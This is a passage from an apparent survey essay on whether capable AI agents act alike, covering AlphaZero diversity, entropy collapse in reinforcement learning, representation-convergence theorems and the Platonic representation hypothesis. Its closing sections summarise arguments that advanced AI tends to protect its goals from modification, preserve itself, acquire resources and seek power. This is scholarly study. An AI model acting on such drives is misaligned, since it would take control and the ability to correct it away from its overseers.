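*PopGen* (2026) found something similar in a simple game in which two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. Each training run settled on a single landmark. Across five groups of four runs, each group covered 2.8 different landmarks on average, which the paper describes as a collapse in variety. But four runs that each picked a landmark at random would cover 2.7 on average, so the observed average gives no sign that the runs shared a preference. A slight shared preference is still possible, because all four runs in one group chose the same landmark, which would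 happen by chance in about 1.6% of groups.

Training runs may differ most in situations that rarely arise. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) compared five training runs in a card game where players give each other hints. The runs largely agreed on common types of play. The largest differences were all in types that each made up less than 1% of plays, where an agent has had little practice and a poor choice has little effect on its overall results.

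### A team trained to play differently

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that shared one network. Nine of them received a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and the bonus disappeared once they differed enough. Most of the ten were stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same number of games. If only one way of playing were close to the best, training the players to differ should have made them weaker.

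The variety made the team stronger. In matches from 74 opening positions, the strongest member of the team was about 30 Elo points better than ordinary AlphaZero. Choosing a player for each opening, based on results in other games from that position, raised the advantage to about 50 points. The strongest player overall was not the best in any single opening. At this level, there were several strong ways to play, each with different strengths.

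Zahavy and colleagues also counted how many different moves the team's players chose in each of 3,233 openings. The average was 1.26 when the players ran one simulation per move, 2.45 with 400 simulations and 1.65 with 100,000. The players got stronger with each increase in search, so variety first rose with strength and then fell. An average of 1.65 means that all the players chose the same move in at least 35% of the openings, even though most of them had been trained to play differently.

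That pattern fits the spinning top, but the researchers offer another explanation. The team trained with 400 simulations per move, and its players may differ most under the conditions they trained in. Training teams with other amounts of search would test this. If the peak moved with the amount of search used in training, it would have little to do with the players' strength.

Variety in training may also require varied opponents. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) evolved weak chess agents and found that playing against the same model erased their individual styles within 7 to 13 generations. Distinct styles, such as a preference for short or long games, emerged only when the agents played a different chess program.

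The AlphaZero experiments also tested whether separately trained copies make the same mistakes, using puzzles that are hard for computers. Picking the most promising answer from three copies of ordinary AlphaZero solved more puzzles than using one copy, so the copies did not all fail on the same puzzles. But they probably shared some blind spots. In a smaller training setup, AlphaZero solved less than 4% of 53 positions, many of them designed to fool computers. When it could practise from those positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96%. It had failed because such positions hardly ever arise when it plays against itself, which would be true of every copy trained the same way.

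## How training on reward concentrates a model's choices

Developers use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to improve language models at mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results. Unlike AlphaZero, which began with random play, a language model starts this training with tendencies it has learned from text. How much the training narrows the model's choices depends on both the rewards and these tendencies.

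A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the network makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or *reward*, is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight attempts are correct, every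 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### The best policy under a penalty for change

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which helps to prevent garbled language and the exploitation of flaws in the reward. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

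Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the answers the policy gives. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and large if the policy often gives answers that were rare under the starting model.

To find the best policy, treat each complete answer as one action, a, with reward r(a). At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so the following quantity has to be the same for every action:

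r(a) − β × [log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + 1] = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which sets out this derivation, describes the result as the starting policy tilted exponentially by the reward. If the starting policy gave every action the same probability, the formula would be the exponential choice rule with β in place of τ. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces that special case to earlier work on reinforcement learning.

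Dividing the formula for action a by the formula for action b gives the odds between them:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favor of the better action by e², or about 7.4. If the two actions started out equally likely, the better one ends up with 88% of the probability. If the better one started at 10%, it ends up with only 45%. When the rewards are equal, the multiplier is 1 whatever the value of β, so the odds stay as they were in the starting model.

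Ties are very common when rewards are pass or fail, because all correct answers earn the same reward. At β = 0.1, the odds of any correct answer against any wrong one grow by a factor of about 22,000, but the correct answers keep their original proportions. Perfect training on this objective would therefore remove the mistakes without changing the variety among correct answers.

Real training can fall short of this ideal policy because a network may be unable to represent it exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a weak penalty then favours narrow policies. Suppose that training can reach only two policies. One keeps most of the variety, is correct 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model. The other nearly always gives the same answer, is correct 99.9% of the time and has a divergence of 5. At β = 0.01, the varied policy scores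 higher on the objective, by 0.970 to 0.949. At β = 0.001, the narrow one scores higher, by 0.994 to 0.979, because its 1.9-point gain in accuracy now outweighs the penalty for its larger divergence.

The software may also optimise something other than the stated objective. Shah and colleagues show that a common way of adding the penalty in GRPO gives a biased estimate of its effect, so training does not move towards the optimum described above. In another setup they tested, the penalty has no effect on average.

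Another option is to reverse the KL term, so that it averages over the starting model's answers instead of the new policy's. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best policy still concentrates on one strategy when that strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to β. The lead must be much larger than under the usual penalty. If two actions start out equally likely, the better one reaches 99% probability when the reward gap is about 4.6 times β under the usual penalty, and about 50 times β under the reversed one. Actions with equal rewards keep their starting proportions under both penalties.

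### Entropy falls as performance rises

Many developers now leave the penalty out. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models without it in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. The models came from four families, had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and were trained on mathematics or coding tasks. In every experiment, policy entropy fell steeply at first and then declined slowly towards zero, while accuracy rose steeply and levelled off. On average, 73% of the loss in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

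A simple curve fitted the relation between the two:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on problems outside the training set, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and type of task. With natural logarithms, exp(H) is the effective number of choices for the next token, so accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes a as governing how efficiently a model converts entropy into performance, and b − a as the highest score that training can reach. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, for example, accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and at most 50%, when entropy reached zero.

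For Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The curve's constants barely changed when the researchers trained one of these models with different reinforcement learning algorithms, but varied smoothly with model size. The researchers caution that the relation may not be universal, because studies with other models or sources of training data found different patterns.

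A good fit between entropy and performance does not mean that lower entropy causes better performance. Both change quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so each would predict the other even if neither affected the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that published results conflict, since some studies find that reducing entropy helps and others find that high-entropy tokens are important for reasoning.

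A more direct test is to reward certainty itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models to be more certain of their outputs without checking whether the answers were right. In most of the models not yet trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose for about 20 steps, then declined and eventually fell below its starting point, even as the models became more certain. The early gain came mainly from following instructions better, with little improvement in reasoning.

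Cui and colleagues also showed that rewarding an action the model already favours lowers the policy's entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one raises it. If a model gives 90% of its probability to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one, learning the right answer raises entropy until the two are equally likely, then lowers it. In their experiments, the tokens that earned above-average rewards were mostly ones the model already favoured, especially on easy problems, so much of the narrowing came from strengthening preferences the starting model already had.

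### Collapse onto one of several equal outcomes

Without a penalty, training can narrow a policy even among outcomes that earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the objective of maximising average reward. They study an idealised learner that chooses directly among outcomes and improves by small, noise-free steps. If outcomes i and j have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and advantages Aᵢ and Aⱼ (here simply reward minus the current average), then

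rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability, because the learner tries common outcomes more often. If i and j are equally good and better than average, they have the same positive advantage, A, and the right-hand side becomes A(pᵢ − pⱼ). The more common outcome then increases its lead only because it is more common.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer the other 50%. The split between the two correct answers starts at 60–40. According to the equation, it becomes about 83–17 when the wrong answer's probability has dropped to 1%, and 93–7 at 0.1%. The drift slows as wrong answers become rarer, because the correct answers' advantage shrinks towards zero. If every possible answer received the same reward from the start, there would be no drift.

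A KL penalty changes which policy is best, although Sinha and colleagues say it only opposes a collapse that is unavoidable as long as average reward remains the objective. Under the penalised optimum, equally good outcomes keep their starting proportions, so a strong enough penalty can stop the drift. The starting model matters whether or not the drift stops, because its preferences either survive or grow.

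One experiment used a grid with two destinations that earned the same reward. Thirty-five paths led to the first and seven to the second. The learner, trained with GRPO, found both early in training but ended up choosing the first nearly every time, even with a bonus for keeping entropy high.

Their remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's share of the attempts. If six of eight attempts reach one correct outcome and two reach another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for the first outcome and 4 for the second, so the rarer outcome gets more credit per attempt. In the grid, this kept the model going to both destinations regularly.

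They also tested language models on puzzles with several valid answers, and measured the share of all valid answers that appeared in a model's samples. With ordinary GRPO, the models found 16% of the valid causal diagrams, 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 9.5% of the valid logical programs. Scaling the rewards raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. These training runs included a KL penalty, which evidently was not enough to preserve the variety of answers. Because the comparison is between training methods, it does not measure how much variety GRPO removed from the starting model.

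### Better results without the loss of entropy

If models had to lose entropy to improve, holding entropy steady would stop them from improving. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to hold it steady in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model's entropy was about 0.37 before training, and they added an entropy bonus whenever it fell below that level.

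| | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Entropy held near its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Average accuracy on five mathematics tests | 20.4% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| Average score on coding and instruction-following | 13.2% | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The model gained 25 percentage points in mathematics while keeping most of its entropy, but its scores outside mathematics improved less than with ordinary training. Coding scores tended to be higher when entropy was lower, though scores on most other tests were only weakly linked to entropy.

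In their main comparison, Jin and colleagues tested 19 versions of the model, trained with different algorithms and settings. Their entropies ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, a factor of about 60, but their average accuracy in mathematics stayed between 42% and 46%. Entropy was therefore a poor guide to which version was more accurate.

Keeping entropy up also preserved the model's ability to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO raised the share of correct answers from 14% to 31% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 60% to 56%. Holding entropy steady raised the share of correct answers to 32% and the share of problems solved at least once to 62%.

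Cui and colleagues found larger gains when they restrained updates on the few tokens that did most to reduce entropy. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their best method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. They also tried to preserve entropy with a plain entropy bonus, which brought no improvement, and with a KL penalty, which lowered performance.

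Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to agents that complete tasks by writing code to operate apps. Of their two methods, REPO gives more credit to unlikely actions that succeed, and ADAPO uses the current entropy to adjust how far each update can raise an action's probability. A 32-billion-parameter model completed 67% of the standard test tasks when trained with ordinary GRPO, 73% with REPO and 78% with ADAPO. On harder tasks, the figures were 46%, 54% and 58%.

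Higher entropy did not always mean better results. A simpler method that trained only on fresh attempts completed 77% of the standard tasks and 61% of the harder ones, although its entropy fell by 36%. On competition mathematics, the entropy-preserving methods showed no clear advantage. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that the models had already trained so much on such problems that they had little left to explore.

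They argue that entropy matters mainly during training, when a model needs to try different approaches to find good ones. The best final policy may still be narrow. Consistent with this view, models that had lost their entropy on one task learned a second task less well.

Some of the narrowing may come from rounding. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software stores certain probabilities so coarsely that it holds back unlikely actions more than it should. In one case, entropy rose instead of collapsing when the arithmetic was more precise. They suggest that rounding may also have caused some of the collapses in earlier studies.

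### Narrow policies can still disagree

Entropy describes one model at a time. Two models that each give 99% of their probability to one of two actions have the same entropy, whichever action each favours. They will agree about 98% of the time if they favour the same action and about 2% of the time if they favour different ones.

Suppose one model starts with a 90% probability of choosing action A over action B, and another starts with a 10% probability. If training takes both to the penalised optimum, they will agree this often:

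| | A's reward is higher by 0.2 | A and B have equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 18% |
| β = 0.1 | 45% | 18% |
| β = 0.05 | 86% | 18% |
| β = 0.02 | more than 99.9% | 18% |

When A is better, weakening the penalty makes the models agree more, as expected from the optimality argument. At β = 0.1, however, the second model's probability of choosing A rises from 10% to 45%, which makes its policy less concentrated. Agreement can therefore increase without entropy falling.

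Concentrating each model's choices isn't sufficient for agreement either. When A and B are equally good, the penalised optimum leaves agreement at 18%. Without the penalty, training away worse actions can push each model further towards its own favourite, and agreement then falls towards zero as both models become more certain. Separate AlphaZero runs similarly settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez.

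Different models can also break ties the same way. In the grid experiment, five times as many paths led to the first destination as to the second because of the grid's layout. Separately trained learners that began by wandering at random would all tend to reach the first destination more often, and so would tend to collapse onto it. They would agree almost perfectly, although neither destination was better. But like the drivers who always take the motorway, they would show no correlated behaviour. They would agree because one destination was easier to find, whereas two learners that each split their choices equally would agree only half the time.

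Narrowing can also make a model's mistakes more consistent. Jin and colleagues found that ordinary training made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and shrank the gap in confidence between them. A model that used to make several mistakes on a problem may come to repeat one. A second model may repeat the same mistake or a different one, and measuring the two models' entropy doesn't show which.

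## Whether solving hard tasks forces agents to represent the world alike

Entropy and agreement rates describe what agents do, but another argument for convergence starts from how they work internally. The argument is that there are few ways to solve a hard task, so any two systems that succeed must work in much the same way. Capable agents might then act alike because they represent the world alike.

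A network's *representation* of an input, such as a photo or a sentence, is the list of numbers one of its layers computes from that input. Two networks represent inputs alike if a simple formula turns one network's numbers into the other's, or if inputs that have similar numbers in one network also have similar numbers in the other.

### The contravariance principle

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins named this argument the *contravariance principle* in 2024. They reasoned that a harder task has fewer solutions among networks of a given size, and that those solutions have more in common. The idea resembles the shrinking set of near-optimal actions, except that the set contains whole networks.

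*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives an exact measure of task difficulty, which Cao and Yamins had not provided. It applies to networks whose layers take weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then apply a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The measure is the smallest number of units that a layer must use to get the error below a chosen level. A ReLU unit is in use if its input is positive for some examples and negative for others, and if the next layer depends on its output.

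They call two layers *weakly aligned* if weighted sums of one network's units, plus constants, reproduce the other's units, and *strongly aligned* if the individual units match one to one, apart from their order and scale.

Their first theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units in use at the earlier layer must match one to one. If that layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 800 of them, at least 80% match. The units must match because ReLU puts a kink in the layer's output where a unit's input crosses zero, and weighted sums cannot remove it. If the two networks had kinks in different places, their next layers could not be weakly aligned.

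The second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer. If no layer has redundant units, strong alignment extends back through the earlier layers. There are exceptions, but a network with randomly chosen parameters would have zero probability of being one.

Real networks may not meet these conditions. Developers usually train networks with far more parameters than the task needs. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network with spare parameters does not necessarily have spare units, and that the continued gains from larger language models suggest the extra capacity is useful. They have not measured how close real networks are to minimal. Training might also favour the exceptional networks, although they see no immediate reason why it would.

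Real networks are also never perfectly aligned, so a further theorem allows for a small mismatch at the final layer. The permitted mismatch can grow with each earlier layer, by factors that nobody has yet calculated for standard networks. For example, if the square of the mismatch quadrupled at each layer, that square would grow about a thousandfold over five layers.

For our question, the theorem's most important condition is that the final layers already match. This is reasonable when each input has one right answer, as when a network names the object in a photo, but less so when several actions are equally good. The AlphaZero runs, for example, were all strong players but preferred different replies in the Ruy Lopez. To argue that capable agents will act alike, we would also need to infer similar outputs from similar internals, which is the reverse of the theorem's inference.

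Some experiments support the broader principle. Yamins and Nayebi cite work on recurrent networks, which process inputs in sequence. In that work, harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar across training runs, even though their weights differed more.

### What a capable agent must know

Other theorems start from how well an agent performs. *Regret* measures how far it falls short of the best possible performance. For goals that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve, Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines it as

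regret = 1 − V/V*

where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability possible. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and this one succeeds 72% of the time, its regret is 0.1.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with limited regret on enough goals must have learned a *world model*, meaning estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and rules that do not change.

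An observer can recover the estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The observer asks the agent to commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or it opens more than k times. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50, switching at about 30. By repeating the question for every k, the observer can work out the probability without looking inside the agent.

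If the true probability is P, the estimate recovered in this way has an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where δ is the agent's highest regret on any of the goals and n is the number of steps in the longest ones. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. An agent with a regret of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, must be just as accurate if it maintains that level on goals of 901 steps. Two agents that meet either standard have estimates within 0.15 of each other, however different their designs.

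The same two agents can disagree much more about rare events. If P is 0.001, each can be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. One could treat the event as impossible while the other considers it several times more likely than it is.

The range of goals matters as much as the level of regret. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without a world model. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the world models recovered from them still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

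Nayebi extends these results to agents that choose partly at random, see only part of their environment and have low regret on average across goals, rather than on every goal. Such agents need memory. Suppose an agent sees the same empty road on two days, but on one day it has heard that a bridge ahead is closed. If the right choice clearly differs between the two days, an agent that forgets the report will do badly on at least one of them.

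If two agents' regret approaches zero on the same tasks and neither remembers distinctions that the tasks don't require, each memory state of one agent must therefore match exactly one memory state of the other. The matching states can still have arbitrarily different labels, and the match covers only what the tasks test. If no task depended on the bridge, one agent could remember the closure and the other forget it with no difference in regret.

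The theory also shows how regret limits disagreement in action. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will happen, and the likelier outcome has probability p. If the agent backs the less likely outcome in a share w of cases, its regret is w(2p − 1)/p. For two agents that each have a regret of 3% on the bet, this gives:

| Probability of the likelier outcome | How often each agent can back the wrong outcome | Lowest possible agreement |
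|---|---|---|
| 51% | 77% | 0% |
| 60% | 9% | 82% |
| 80% | 4% | 92% |

Low regret therefore forces these agents to act alike when one bet is clearly better and both want to win it, but it barely constrains their choices when the odds are nearly even.

Agents that act identically can still hold different beliefs. If one agent puts the chance of rain at 60% and another puts it at 90%, both will bet on rain at even odds. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices on every such yes-or-no bet can leave the underlying probabilities undetermined. Bets at many different odds would reveal them, because as the odds for betting on rain got worse, the first agent would stop well before the second.

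### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These theorems concern agents or networks that face the same tasks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that networks trained for different purposes, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and networks increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

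They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, which is called the contravariance principle. Larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which should rule out many complicated ones.

A mathematical example shows how networks trained on images and networks trained on text could come to represent the world alike. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur together. In the ideal case, the similarity they give two observations is the logarithm of how much more often the pair occurs together than chance would predict, plus a constant. If every event had exactly one image and one description, these frequencies would be the same for images as for descriptions, and so would the similarities. Real captions leave out most of what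 is in a picture. Consistent with the theory, Huh and colleagues found that language and vision models agreed better when the captions were more detailed.

Huh and colleagues mainly measured the overlap between nearest neighbours. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten, so the models clearly had something in common. The paper left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

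### Does similarity really rise with scale?

Larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that unrelated representations can get high scores on some measures when each contains many numbers and there are few examples to compare. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance.

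To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the examples so that images no longer matched their captions, recalculated the best score each time, and counted only similarity above nearly all of the shuffled scores. They applied this to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the examples in one model with those in the other. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while nearest-neighbour overlap kept a correlation of about 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but found little evidence that the overall arrangement is converging.

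You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They tested a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links all the examples in each model with the shortest possible set of connections, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also tended to rise with capability, but the trend flattened when they required the distances to match as well.

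Shi, Han and colleagues challenged both interpretations in an October 2026 reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that about 88% of the links shared by two models joined an example to its nearest neighbour, so the new global measure mostly repeated the local one. They also showed that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend, because the layer most prone to chance similarity sets the threshold even if the best real match is in another layer. In one family of language models with only three sizes, the correction changed the rank correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers and prepared the data as in the original study, correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested.

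Global convergence therefore remains an open question, and the evidence for the local trend is weaker than it first appeared. In another family, scaling the data differently changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Because this routine preprocessing choice reversed both trends, the results only weakly support a general law.

### More alike on the problems they fail

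If models converge because they find the right solution, their representations should be most alike on problems they solve. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) tested 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and found the opposite. The average similarity between representations, measured by CKA, was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Adding two models of about 70 billion parameters gave a similar gap.

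In mathematics, the result was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones, while questions in the other subjects allow more routes to the answer. This explanation would fit the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They suggest formal logic as a further test.

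They also found that networks with random, untrained parameters were more similar on average (0.86) than trained ones (0.61). Much of the similarity between models may therefore come from their common design, and training may make them less alike. However, these scores were uncorrected, and the comparison of hard and easy problems used only about 200 problems in each group. Because the representations contain thousands of numbers, chance similarity could be large with so few problems, and it could differ between the groups.

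The result most relevant to acting alike is that pairs of models had more similar representations when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Similarity fell from 0.875 in the layers before a model's eventual success or failure became detectable to 0.274 in the layers after. Models seem to represent a question in similar ways at first and then process it differently, although some of the drop may occur because late layers prepare words from each model's own vocabulary.

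### Equally good models that differ

The statistician Leo Breiman made a contrary observation in 2001, that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In one of his examples, an analyst picks five of 30 variables to predict an outcome. Of the 142,506 possible choices, several can be almost equally accurate yet imply quite different conclusions about which variables matter.

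Models with the same accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they can disagree on up to 20% of them, because they may never make the same mistake. At 99% accuracy, they can disagree on at most 2%. Greater capability therefore reduces the Rashomon effect when questions have clear answers. The reduction is smaller when even the best prediction is often wrong, as in judging who will repay a loan. Two forecasters with close to the best possible accuracy can still disagree about many applicants whose chances of repaying are close to even.

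High test scores are also weak evidence of how a model will perform on cases outside the test. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem *underspecification*. They trained models that differed only in their random seeds and scored nearly the same on standard tests. The models performed differently under unfamiliar conditions, such as when given eye scans from a type of camera that was not in the training data. This result is compatible with the contravariance principle, because a demanding test restricts the models that pass it only in the respects that it tests.

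Two networks can even have different representations while giving exactly the same outputs. If one network doubles an internal number and halves the weight that the next layer gives it, the output stays the same. Shi and colleagues studied this in simple linear networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Under ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size agreed on the relative distances between inputs. Adding a small penalty on large weights made agreement reliable from 4,096 examples.

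### From a shared picture to a shared action

Even if capable agents do come to have the same world model, that model alone would not determine what they do. Richens and colleagues describe planning as deriving a policy from a world model and a goal, and say that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective. Their theorem also shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

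For example, two drivers may both know that the motorway takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, while the old road always takes 40. The motorway's average is 36 minutes, so a driver who wants the shortest average trip will take it. A driver who wants the best chance of arriving within 45 minutes will take the old road. They always choose different roads even though they agree on every probability. Drivers with the same objective could also choose differently if two roads met it equally well.

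A shared world model can still produce correlated behaviour between agents with different goals. If a commuter and a tow-truck driver both expect a jam on the motorway, the commuter will avoid it and the driver will head towards it. Their movements will be negatively correlated from day to day because both respond to the same forecast.

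## Why different goals limit how alike capable agents become

The commuter and the tow-truck driver react to the same forecast in opposite ways, and more skill would not make them act more alike. Skill moves each agent towards its own best action, so how alike two skilled agents become depends on how similar their best actions are.

### A ceiling on correlation

The earlier model of action as signal plus noise gave both agents the same signal. Suppose instead that each agent has its own signal, which is its own best response to the situation, and let r be the correlation between the two signals. If the signals have equal variance, and the noise is independent and equally large for both agents, then

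correlation = r × Var(signal) / (Var(signal) + Var(noise))

As the noise vanishes, the correlation between the agents' actions approaches r instead of 1. With a signal variance of 1, it changes like this:

| Standard deviation of noise | r = 1 | r = 0.3 | r = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.48 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

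The last column could describe an ice-cream seller and a soup seller deciding how much to stock. Hot weather raises the ice-cream seller's best order and lowers the soup seller's, so their orders move in opposite directions more reliably as both get better at forecasting demand. If their average orders are equal, the typical gap between their orders still shrinks, from about 3.3 to 1.9 as the noise falls from 2 to 0.5, because both sellers make fewer large forecasting errors.

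The value of r depends on circumstances as well as goals. Suppose the ice-cream seller's best order depends only on temperature, while a sandwich seller's depends mostly on how many people are out (weight 0.95) and slightly on temperature (weight 0.3). If temperature and crowds are uncorrelated, r is 0.3. If warm days bring more people out, so that temperature and crowds have a correlation of 0.5, r rises to about 0.69, even though neither seller's goals have changed.

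Opposed interests also don't always make r negative. The buyer of a house wants a low price and the seller wants a high one, but both raise their offers when prices in the area go up.

A low correlation between two agents could come from noise or from different goals. With AI agents, we can separate these causes by running each agent twice in the same situations. At a noise level of 0.5, an agent's two runs have a correlation of 0.8. If two different agents have a correlation of 0.24, dividing by 0.8 corrects for the noise and gives an r of 0.3. But this method counts any mistake an agent makes consistently as part of its goals.

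Shared goals can also look like correlated errors. If two drivers both avoid tolls and a researcher scores them only on travel time, they will seem to make the same mistake whenever the toll road is faster.

### Different goals, same means

Even agents with unrelated goals may need the same things to achieve them. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies.

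In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, which he called *instrumental convergence*. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same things because these make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If he is right, capable agents could act more alike than their final goals would suggest.

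Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both point out that Bostrom's statement combines a claim about what would help agents with a claim about what they will do. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people who could use the money won't try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. Only the claim about what agents will do predicts that they will act alike.

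### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the idea for agents that act optimally. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork. Going left leads to a single final state, and going right leads to a room from which it can choose any of nine others. In 90% of the possible ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten states, the highest reward is on the right, so going right is optimal.

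Two optimal agents whose rewards are assigned independently and at random will therefore make the same choice at the fork 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but they will reach the same final state only 10% of the time. If the larger room is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, their first moves will also be correlated, because both agents usually go toward the larger room.

The general result requires a kind of symmetry, in which swapping some pairs of states would turn every future open after going left into one open after going right. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states on either side. Under these conditions, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour going right as favour going left.

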